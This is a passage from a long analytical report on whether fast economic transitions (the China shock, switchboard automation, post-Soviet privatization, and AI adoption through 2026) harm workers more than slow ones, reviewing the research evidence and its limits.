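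The best-known disagreement is about whether workers move away from exposed regions. In the model of the China shock by Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), movement between regions plays an important role over the long run. If workers do leave exposed towns, the losses there fade, and slowing the imports mainly avoids some of the transition costs. But Autor and colleagues found little support for this mechanism, since exposed workers in their data moved less. A model that relies on it may therefore understate how long the losses last.

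Models also differ on why people stop working. In one by Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues, people lose their jobs for a while because wages can't fall quickly enough. Speed would matter a lot here, because inflation can gradually erode wages over thirty years but not over five. In models by Kim and Vogel, joblessness can be permanent because the available work has become permanently worse, which could also happen if the change were slow. *Trade Adjustment* starts from a simple theory in which workers lose money only until enough of them have left the exposed industry for wages to even out. If that were right, the whole 46 percent would be an adjustment cost. But the theory assumes that the losses end this way, and the earnings records can't confirm it.

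### Disputes about the size of the damage

Some critics think the studies have led people to exaggerate the national harm. *You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the research is mainly about how some places did relative to others, not about the overall effect of trade with China. *Places versus people* describes its estimates the same way. If the imports helped every town equally, a comparison between towns would not show that benefit.

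The economists James Heckman and Hanming Fang argued in a 2025 newspaper article that the China shock mostly moved jobs from one region to another, that cheap imports greatly benefited consumers, and that automation destroyed more factory jobs than trade did. They accepted that exposed communities suffered and that most displaced workers did not move away. *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* (Pethokoukis, 2025) summarizes their argument.

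On the first point, *The China Syndrome* had already noted that trade was lopsided. In 2007 the United States bought $330 billion of goods from China and sold China $57 billion, so new export jobs elsewhere were unlikely to make up for the losses. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some industries may have grown in other regions, where their local estimates wouldn't show it. If Heckman and Fang are right, the case that speed caused harm may even be stronger. If the country had ended up with as many jobs as before, much of the harm would have come from the difficulty of moving people into them, and more time could have helped with that.

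The 2021 persistence study found a small overall benefit to the American economy, according to Brookings. But even with generous estimates of what consumers gained, Autor and colleagues calculated that average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones.

Automation is unlikely to explain the local damage, because *Trade Adjustment* reports that the places most exposed to imports were not especially exposed to computers. It could still explain more of the national decline. Bertrand (2021), in a published comment on the persistence study, questioned how much of that decline the China shock accounts for, but accepted that it may have badly hurt some communities for the long run. Estimates of the national share vary widely. *The China Syndrome* attributes to imports 44 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment, as a share of the working-age population, between 1990 and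 2007. The figure is 21 percent if it includes only imports that came from changes in China, rather than from American demand. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that direct losses were about 10 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost between 1999 and 2011. Autor and colleagues put the share at 55 percent for 2000 to 2019. The evidence of local harm is much firmer than the evidence for any of these national shares.

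### Is AI another China shock?

In May 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in *Is AI the New China Shock* that AI was "following the same playbook". He pointed out that national unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, because growth elsewhere offset much of the damage. He expects AI to create more than enough opportunities to replace the jobs it eliminates. His forecast may be right about total jobs and still leave out most of what went wrong after 2001. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, and in the towns exposed to Chinese imports, the new jobs came a decade later and went largely to people other than those who had lost theirs.

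The Economic Innovation Group is also optimistic, but because it thinks the two shocks are different. Most of the 5 percent of workers most exposed to Chinese imports had no education beyond high school. In its broadest category of AI-exposed workers, which makes up 27 percent of the workforce, only 17 percent have that little education and 43 percent are in the top third of earners. Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across the country, with the ten most exposed commuting zones at only 1.2 times the average. Since educated and well-paid workers came through the China shock with little lasting loss, the organization expects AI to do less damage.

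One of the group's economists, Adam Ozimek, draws a lesson about resilience in The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026). He notes that Raleigh and San Jose were among the places most exposed to Chinese imports and did fine, which he credits to their educated workforces. In the terms of the queue example, they had more capacity to adjust. (San Jose may be a special case. *Places versus people* leaves its commuting zone out because high-wage jobs grew so unusually fast there.)

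But the comparison has a weakness. Well-paid workers escaped the China shock partly by moving to industries that faced no Chinese competition, which employed 82 percent of American workers. An accountant who loses a job to AI may find that the obvious alternatives are other office jobs that AI can also do. The accountant would then be more like the low-paid factory workers who kept moving from one exposed industry to another. The Economic Innovation Group's measure of exposure also relies partly on ratings by an early version of GPT-4, and later models can do more.

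The group admits that its conclusion might fail if AI arrived much faster than Chinese imports did, since replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing a program. It thinks AI is unlikely to arrive that fast because data centers take years to build. It adds that central banks can respond better to a national slump than to trouble in a few towns, and that rapid growth would create demand for other workers. The time needed to build data centers is a reason to expect slower change, but it doesn't show that fast change would be harmless. Lower interest rates can support spending, but they do little to shorten the wait for retraining.

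Autor rejects the parallel between the China shock and AI, although he once guessed, with Dorn and Hanson, that losing a job hurts as much whether imports or technology cause it. In a podcast interview quoted in Rogelberg's *The gains will be substantial* (2026), he said that American firms experienced Chinese imports as "a pure negative competitive shock". A rival was suddenly charging much less, and they gained nothing from it. AI, by contrast, can make the firm that uses it more productive. He still expects AI to displace workers, but by taking over particular functions across many industries rather than by closing the factories of one town.

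This difference also affects speed. A furniture maker in 2002 couldn't choose when Chinese competition would arrive, whereas a firm can choose when to adopt AI and could let its staff shrink through retirement. But a firm that profits from AI has a reason to adopt it early, especially if its competitors are.

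## Do other historical transitions separate speed from size?

In most of the other transitions that researchers have studied, the fast cases differed from the slow ones in more than speed. A comparison of Russian towns whose main employers were privatized at different rates in the 1990s comes closest to isolating speed. More working-age men died in the towns that privatized faster, but the slower towns may also have privatized less overall. The other cases are more useful for seeing who is harmed by a sudden change and what reduces the harm.

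### Telephone operators

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, could choose when to automate, as a firm can with AI. Until about 1920 its operators, nearly all of them young women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. The change was slow nationally. Dial service reached 32 percent of the company's telephones by 1930, 60 percent by 1940, and the last ones in 1978. But after two or three years of preparation, engineers usually switched a whole small or medium-sized city over in a few minutes.

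In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities of up to 100,000 people before and after the switch, using cities that had not switched as a benchmark. The timing of some switches was close to accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

To learn what happened to women who already had the job, they traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They used online family trees to follow women who had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched. Among operators of all ages who still worked, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of operators from other cities.

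Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group that AT&T mostly hired, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed. More of them became secretaries or waitresses, and the youngest tended to end up in the lower-paid restaurant jobs. (The margin of error on total employment runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9, so the study can't quite exclude a loss of all those jobs.)

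Both groups faced the same shortage of operator jobs in their city, but the younger women could choose other work from the start, while the existing operators had already built a career. This suggests that much of the harm came from the transition and would not have recurred in each new generation. The comparison doesn't show how much a slower switch would have helped the existing operators. Large cities switched over piece by piece, but Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual operators only in smaller cities, where the switch was usually sudden.

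Turnover rates suggest that most operators didn't need a slower switch. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to internal AT&T memos. At that rate, only 22 percent of the operators in a city would still be there three years later. The company expected dial equipment to eliminate up to 80 percent of operator jobs in large cities, so it could in principle have made nearly the whole cut by hiring only temporary staff during the preparations. But the average rate didn't apply to the older women who meant to stay. They were the most likely to end up out of work, and three years was still a short time for them.

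The state of the local economy also mattered. In the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression, the switch did reduce young women's employment. The technology was the same and arrived just as suddenly, but there were fewer other jobs to take.

### Occupations that shrank slowly

An occupation can also shrink over decades, as people retire and employers hire fewer replacements. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedes from 1985, when they were 25 to 36, until 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if American employment in it fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016, and checked that the same occupations had tended to do badly in Sweden. The declining occupations included typing, one of the jobs that had absorbed would-be telephone operators.

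People who started in declining occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less over the whole period than similar people in other occupations. The 2 percent figure comes from comparing them with people in similar occupations and industries. Those who started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost more, 8 to 11 percent. Losses were also larger during Sweden's recessions.

The loss for each job that disappeared may have been no smaller in Sweden than in American layoffs. Edin and colleagues point out that the average Swedish loss is generally smaller than the loss from mass layoffs, which fits the idea that slow change is gentler, but their average includes people who never lost a job. Even so, 2 to 5 percent over 28 years comes to between 0.6 and 1.4 years of earnings, compared with 1.4 years for the American men in Davis and von Wachter's study who were laid off in good times.

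The bias could also run in the opposite direction. In the model Edin and colleagues use, workers who see a decline coming avoid the occupation if they have good alternatives. Those who enter anyway are less able to switch later, so the average loss within the occupation is larger than it would be after a surprise decline. A study that follows only people already in the occupation could therefore miss part of the benefit of a slow, predictable decline, because it leaves out the workers who avoided the occupation.

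The Swedish study can't separate speed from size, because it measures how far occupations shrank over three decades, not how quickly. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may have limited workers' losses, but Edin and colleagues found similarly modest, though less certain, losses in the United States, so Swedish policy is probably not the whole explanation.

### Harm that grows after the change is over

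In Brazil, the damage from tariff cuts kept growing long after the cuts were made. Brazil cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s, at about the same time as Colombia. *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) compared Brazilian regions much as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had compared American regions exposed to Chinese imports. A region was harder hit if more of its workers were in industries that lost a lot of tariff protection.

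Earnings and formal employment (jobs registered with the government) fell in the harder-hit regions relative to the others. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. An earlier version of the research, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, reports that many people in these regions were out of work for years before finding informal jobs. The working-age population hardly changed in response, so migration didn't close the gap.

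A researcher who looks at a fast change after ten years may see only a third of the harm. It is less clear that speed caused that harm. If the losses came from people waiting for new jobs, they should have shrunk as those people found work. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak instead attribute the losses to investment slowly shifting away from the damaged regions, and to the remaining firms becoming less productive as others around them disappeared. If they are right, the regions were gradually moving toward a worse long-run state, and slower tariff cuts might only have delayed it.

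A slower cut in protection could still have given a region time to attract new industries before the old ones left. Researchers can't test this with the Brazilian data, because the reform followed one national timetable and regions differed mainly in how much protection they lost.

### Privatization and death rates

After communism fell, governments privatised state firms at very different speeds. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 7 million extra premature deaths in the former Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, with working-age men the worst affected.

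In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) attributed part of the rise in deaths after communism to the speed of privatization. They defined mass privatization as the transfer of at least a quarter of large state firms within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to insiders such as managers. Using data for 1989 to 2002, they found that these programs were associated with a 12.8 percent rise in the death rate of men aged 15 to 59 (confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7 percent). They suggested unemployment as one link, since male unemployment rose by 56 percent. In countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organization, the estimated rise in deaths was only 3.4 percent and could have been zero.

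John Earle and Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce the result in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They looked only at the former Soviet Union, because the original study had found no link between mass privatization and mortality in central and eastern Europe. They recoded the measure of mass privatization, which didn't match its published description, allowed a delay of one or two years before privatization affected deaths, and let each country have its own long-term trend in mortality. Any one of these changes weakened the link substantially, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and separate trends, privatization seemed to lower mortality.

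The correction to the coding is hard to dispute. The separate trends are more debatable, since they could absorb part of a real effect if privatization started a long rise in deaths. Still, the result changes sign under reasonable assumptions, so it is weak evidence for any conclusion.

The unemployment link has problems too. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle described data on nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine inherited from socialism. Privatized firms didn't systematically cut more jobs than comparable state firms, and in Russia they cut fewer.

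The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* recounts another objection, from *The Economist*, that Poland had gone through "shock therapy" without Russia's rise in deaths. But Poland freed its prices and trade almost at once while selling its large state firms slowly. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that all fast reform kills people, and provides little evidence about fast privatization.

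Azarova and colleagues, including King and McKee, studied the question again with a much better design. They chose 20 towns in European Russia that each depended on one big employer. In ten of them, the firm had transferred at least 90 percent of its shares within two years. In the other ten, it had transferred less than half in every two-year period between 1992 and 1998. The researchers matched the two groups on eight characteristics from around the start of the reforms, including mortality, income and alcohol poisoning, then interviewed nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners.

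Between 1992 and 1998, 11 percent of the men studied in the fast towns died, compared with 9 percent in the slow towns. The table shows how much higher men's death rates were in the fast towns after various adjustments.

| Comparison of fast and slow towns | Extra male mortality | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998, adjusted for age, education and occupation | 17% | 5 to 31% |
| Same, also adjusted for drinking, smoking, marriage and poverty | 13% | 1 to 26% |
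| Same as the first row, allowing for other differences between towns | 17% | 1 to 36% |
| 1999–2006, adjusted for age, education and occupation | 18% | 8 to 30% |

Two checks make the result more convincing. Death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatization. They also did not differ among relatives who had spent most of the 1990s living elsewhere.

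Alcohol is the main rival explanation for the Russian deaths. A Soviet campaign against drinking had saved lives in the late 1980s, and the regions where it had saved the most later had larger increases in mortality. This could easily distort a comparison between countries. The town study is less vulnerable because the matched towns started with similar rates of alcohol poisoning and death.

Job loss doesn't seem to explain the gap between the towns, since 13 percent of men in both groups were out of work in the 1990s. That supports Earle on this point. Azarova and colleagues suggest other causes, including stress and the loss of services. Soviet employers had provided housing, health care and child care, and local governments short of money had to take these over. If a factory stops paying for a town's only clinic, a slower change might give someone else time to take it over before it closes.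 A closure that more time would have prevented is a harm of speed, but nobody has shown that such closures caused these deaths.

The study still isn't a fixed-endpoint comparison, because some of the slow towns may have had less privatization in total. A firm would count as slow whether it sold 20 percent of its shares every year or sold 30 percent and then stopped. Fast privatization also often meant vouchers and giveaways, so the firms may have ended up with different kinds of owners. The gap in deaths was as wide in 1999–2006 as before, which could mean that the rapid change did lasting damage or that the towns still differed in ways unrelated to speed. With only ten towns on each side, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

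### China changed quickly and gained enormously

China itself is the most important counterexample. The share of its workers in farming fell from nearly 70 percent in 1980 to about 24 percent in 2020, a shift that took the United States roughly a century. Over the same 40 years, China's income per person rose more than twentyfold, and close to 800 million people escaped extreme poverty. If China had taken twice as long, the transition might have been smoother, but hundreds of millions of people would have stayed poor for decades longer.

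Part of the explanation is that most people moved from farms to factory jobs because the jobs paid more. Their families generally kept the right to farm their land. When exports collapsed in 2008 and 2009, Chinese officials estimated that about 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs, but many could go back to their villages.

The government also dismantled the old economy slowly while the new one grew quickly. In the 1980s state firms still had to deliver fixed quantities at planned prices, but they could sell anything beyond that at market prices. Most kept their workers until the mid-1990s. When the state sector later shrank fast, the harm looked more familiar. By the government's count, state firms laid off 28 million people between 1998 and 2003, and many older workers struggled to find work again.

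Together with the experience of the telephone operators, this suggests that how fast old jobs and services disappear matters more than how fast new ones arrive. Even very fast growth need not leave many people stranded if it outpaces the losses. China's experience is only a partial guide, though, because China was catching up with richer countries and could adopt technologies that others had already tried.

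Russia could not simply have copied China's gradual reform. Most Chinese workers in 1980 were farmers, so new industries could hire them without existing firms having to close. Most Russian workers already had jobs in state firms and offices, so even a gradual reform would have had to move a far larger share of workers out of such jobs than China's did.

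## Has the speed of AI adoption harmed workers so far?

American workers as a whole show little sign of harm from AI, but young people entering the occupations most exposed to it are finding fewer jobs. Nobody has shown that the speed of adoption is the reason, and adoption looks fast or slow depending on what one counts.

### How fast is adoption?

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey several thousand American adults at a time and publish the results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. In August 2026, 60.8 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code), and 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs.

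*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares AI with earlier technologies, using questions modeled on a government survey about computers. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25 percent of workers used a computer on the job. About the same share used generative AI at work in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. When use at home is included, AI spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet. According to the tracker, AI has since reached about 44 percent of workers, in a third of the time that personal computers took.

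The comparison favors AI, because adopting a computer meant buying expensive hardware, whereas a worker can try ChatGPT for free in a few minutes. The 44 percent figure may also be a little high. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that work use rose from 40.7 percent in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May 2026. By August it had fallen back to its November level. One survey is not enough to show that adoption has stalled, but the drop is a reason not to rely heavily on any single quarter's figure.

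Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| What is counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Firms that use AI | about 18% | End of 2025 |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Work hours that it saves | 2.1% | August 2026 |

The figure for firms comes from a Census Bureau survey. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) compared it with two other surveys. One of those found that 78 percent of the labor force works at a firm that has adopted AI, TechInformed reports. Both figures can be right, because a survey of firms counts a bakery and a bank equally, and large firms employ far more people. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a firm that used it for marketing could answer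 no. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) notes that a broader question raised the reported rate. Differences in wording also seem to explain why European firms appear to be ahead of American ones even though European workers use AI less.

Hours are a better guide to how much work has changed. If AI users work average hours, 5.3 percent of all hours comes to about five hours a week for each user, and the time saved comes to about two. A small group of heavy users raises these averages. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that 9 percent of workers account for more than half of all the hours saved, while 55 percent do not use AI regularly. These figures are workers' own estimates, and two hours saved may lead to more output, longer breaks or nothing that an employer would notice.

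Reorganizing work around AI takes even longer. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate. They are doing parts of the same job faster. Jobs are more likely to disappear when a firm reorganizes work around AI, so the number of users can rise quickly for years before many workers are displaced.

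### The argument that people set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect this gap between use and reorganization to last. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow", on a scale of decades (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). They separate four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies then build a product, such as a code editor that uses the model. Individuals adopt it early to make simple apps, and people and organizations adapt only later to what it makes possible.

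Each stage has its own speed, and the last stage depends on people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electricity, where factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines. If AI is similar, its capabilities can improve quickly without causing rapid job loss, and workers will have time to adjust without anyone slowing AI down.

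Most of the 2026 figures fit this account. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that actual use covers only a fraction of what the models could do. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they used AI for, and called adoption "widespread but shallow". The St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that more than 80 percent of occupations have an adoption rate of at least 20 percent, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a rate of at least 50 percent among the people who perform them. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes seem to limit adoption in some occupations. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of what AI can do predicts 61 percent.

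Programmers are the main exception. About 80 percent of them already use AI, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, so the early stages of adoption clearly don't take decades in every occupation. Use may also deepen quickly. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that much of the shallow use comes from inexperience. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for AI agents, because people have less to learn when a system can carry out a whole project.

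Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of workers using AI at work rose from 33 to 45 percent. If use follows an S-curve that ends with every worker using AI, that pace takes about 15 years to get from 10 to 90 percent, which is close to the slow path in Levy Yeyati's queue model. If use levels off at 60 percent of workers, getting from 10 to 90 percent of that level takes less than nine years. Both are much slower than his fast path of 4.4 years, though the comparison is loose because his model is about tasks automated rather than people using a tool.

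### Has the mix of jobs changed unusually fast?

If AI were displacing workers quickly, the mix of occupations should be changing quickly too. Economists measure this change, which they call occupational churn, by adding up how much each occupation's share of employment has risen or fallen. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers tracked churn in the United States back to 1880 and found less of it from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they measured. Steam power and electricity changed the mix of jobs far more, though over decades.

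The Budget Lab at Yale, a research center, compared how much the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release with how much it changed during earlier waves of technology. Its index is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. For instance, if 3 percent of all jobs shift from clerks to nurses, the index is 3 percent. After 33 months, the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than over a period of the same length during the internet's early spread, and some of that shift had begun before ChatGPT. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the result as broad stability.

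Churn measures how fast the job market is changing, so a low figure means that workers have not yet faced a fast change. It doesn't show whether a fast change would hurt them. Churn is also poor at detecting concentrated harm. The period with the least churn in Deming, Ong and Summers's data includes the whole China shock, which did lasting damage to particular towns but barely changed the national mix of occupations.

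### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of harm so far comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that were in the data throughout, and ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. The exposed group is therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

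Employers produced the gap by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers in both exposed and other jobs became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay hardly differed between the two groups. Employment losses are largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and don't appear where people mostly use it to help with tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Other researchers have proposed several alternatives:

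- **Interest rates** rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates are a poor explanation for the drop in entry-level hiring in particular. Adjusting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the estimate almost unchanged.
- **The pandemic** did less damage to young people's employment in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and some of the later fall just reversed that advantage. But the advantage had disappeared by November 2022, and the most exposed occupations have since fallen about 17 percentage points behind the least exposed.
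- **Remote work** may make employers reluctant to take on beginners. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using different data, found that it accounts for little.
- **Education** is the most serious problem. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Adding interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which could be chance.

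The education result may reflect something other than AI that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the Census Bureau's large annual survey, young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 2.2 percentage points behind those in the least exposed by 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The Census gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The firms in the ADP sample are larger than typical firms, so the gap may be real there but much smaller elsewhere.

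The effect of speed is also hard to study because exposure to AI isn't the same as adoption. Bick and colleagues found that several exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use across occupations. Receptionists count as fairly exposed, but only 7.6 percent of them use AI. Surveys of workers miss some adoption too, since an employer can replace a receptionist with an automated phone line without any receptionist using AI. Bick and colleagues also warn against inferring occupations from chat logs, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues use to distinguish the two kinds of AI use.

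In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard measured adoption directly, linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish data end in 2024 and the result mainly concerns people who already had jobs, who also did fine in the ADP records.

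### When slow hiring is a cost of speed

If AI is causing the drop in hiring, employers are adjusting by not replacing people who leave, which should be the gentlest way to do it. This protects existing staff but shifts the harm to people looking for a first job. By contrast, automation hurt the women already working as telephone operators, while the next generation found other work.

A hiring freeze can still do more harm when the change is fast. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people in their early twenties and a quarter leave each year, so employers hire 250 replacements. AI then reduces the number of jobs to 800 without layoffs. Once the change is complete, employers will hire 200 people a year, however long the change took.

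| Time taken to go from 1,000 jobs to 800 | Hires per year before | Fewest hires in any year | Hires per year afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 250 | 185 | 200 |
| 2 years | 250 | 125 | 200 |

The lasting fall from 250 to 200 comes from the size of the change. The temporary drop to 125 comes mostly from its speed, and it hurts people who finish college that year. So if entry-level hiring partly recovers while AI use stays high, speed caused some of the harm. If hiring stays at its low, the cause was the size of the change or something other than AI.

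It is too early to run that test, but the ADP figures allow a cruder one. The shortfall in young workers reached 15 percent over the 32 months to July 2025 and grew by another 4 percentage points over the next 11 months. That is slightly slower growth per month than before. Over those 11 months, AI models improved a great deal and more people used them at work, so there is no sign yet that the damage is accelerating.

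New graduates have the least room to adjust, because they chose their field years earlier. A student who started college in the fall of 2022 picked a school, and often a major, before ChatGPT existed, and graduated into the job market of 2026. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for graduates of the most AI-exposed majors and initial earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. If the same change had taken thirty years, most students would have seen it coming. The first few months of work are too short a period to show whether these graduates will catch up.

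Students are already responding to AI. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in the fall of 2026 and by 18 percent over two years, according to *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026). This is more an adjustment than a harm, and *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026), which models early careers, finds that changes in people's first choice of occupation soften automation's effect on relative wages over the long run. But the students who stayed away in 2026 would not have graduated until about 2030, so their choice doesn't help those who had already entered the field. The field had also been growing quickly until recently, and some of the graduates' trouble may come from their large numbers.

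### What the national figures can show

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). If displaced workers were queuing for jobs nationwide, unemployment would probably have been higher. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work, and they account for most of the lost output in Levy Yeyati's model.

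Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 60,000 a year, less than a third of the yearly job losses from the China shock and about 0.2 percent of all American layoffs and business closures in an ordinary year. The count relies on the reasons companies give, and a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or use AI to cut jobs and give another reason. The count also leaves out vacancies that firms decided not to fill, which is where the ADP records show the harm.

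How closely the layoffs were bunched together is more useful for judging speed than their total over three and a half years. Goldman also estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend. That is more than the number of layoffs, but a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician in another state within a year.

The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* describes a regional survey in which most firms expected few or no AI-related staffing changes over the next year, though many thought they would need different skills.

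### Comparing fast and slow adopters

No country or industry has finished adopting AI, so nobody can yet compare a fast and a slow path to the same endpoint. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe and among European countries, which could support a partial comparison. A researcher could compare countries when they reach the same level of use rather than on the same date. For example, if AI use reached 40 percent of workers in three years in the United States and in eight years in another country, the researcher could test whether young Americans had lost more by that point than young workers in the other country.

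Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because the differences in speed between the countries are not random. *Mind the Gap* traces much of the difference to the makeup of the workforce and of firms, and links adoption to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. A well-managed firm may adopt AI sooner and also treat its workers better as it does, which would make fast adoption look harmless. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that studies comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't already face this problem. Firms may also cut hiring before they adopt AI, because they expect it to do the work later.

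The comparison also depends on how much change workers can absorb. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations that cover 95.9 percent of the American workforce. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* explains that the index combines workers' savings, age, local labor market density and ability to transfer their skills to other jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million are in highly exposed occupations with low capacity, many of them clerical.

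The index is useful for deciding whom to help, but of little use for estimating how fast a change the economy could handle. It rates how well a worker would cope with losing a job, regardless of how many others are losing theirs. It also doesn't measure how many people can change occupations in a year, a number Levy Yeyati had to assume.

Clerical workers would find a sudden change hardest, but they may have more time to adjust because they tend to use AI much less than their exposure scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest this is partly because of privacy rules and modest technical skills. Clerical workers could lose this protection quickly if employers start buying systems that do the whole job without clerks having to learn to use them.

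## What happens when AI changes faster than laws, schools and other institutions?

Institutions can fall behind AI in two ways. A rule, or the evidence behind it, may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Or the rule may be fine, but more cases arrive than officials can process. Hiring more staff can fix the second problem but not the first.

### Rules that arrive late

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant gave two reasons for the "pacing problem", the gap between new technologies and the law. Legislators wrote many laws as if technology would stay much the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt. The gap can therefore widen even if technology doesn't speed up.

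Acting early is also difficult. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do, but that by the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

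Collingridge's dilemma exists at any speed, but whether speed makes it worse depends on what prompts lawmakers to act. Suppose a technology spreads at a steady rate until 1,000 systems are in use, and each system does some harm every year until a single rule covers them all. The table compares the results if the technology takes five years to spread and if it takes thirty.

| When the rule arrives | Time to spread | Systems in use by then | System-years without the rule |
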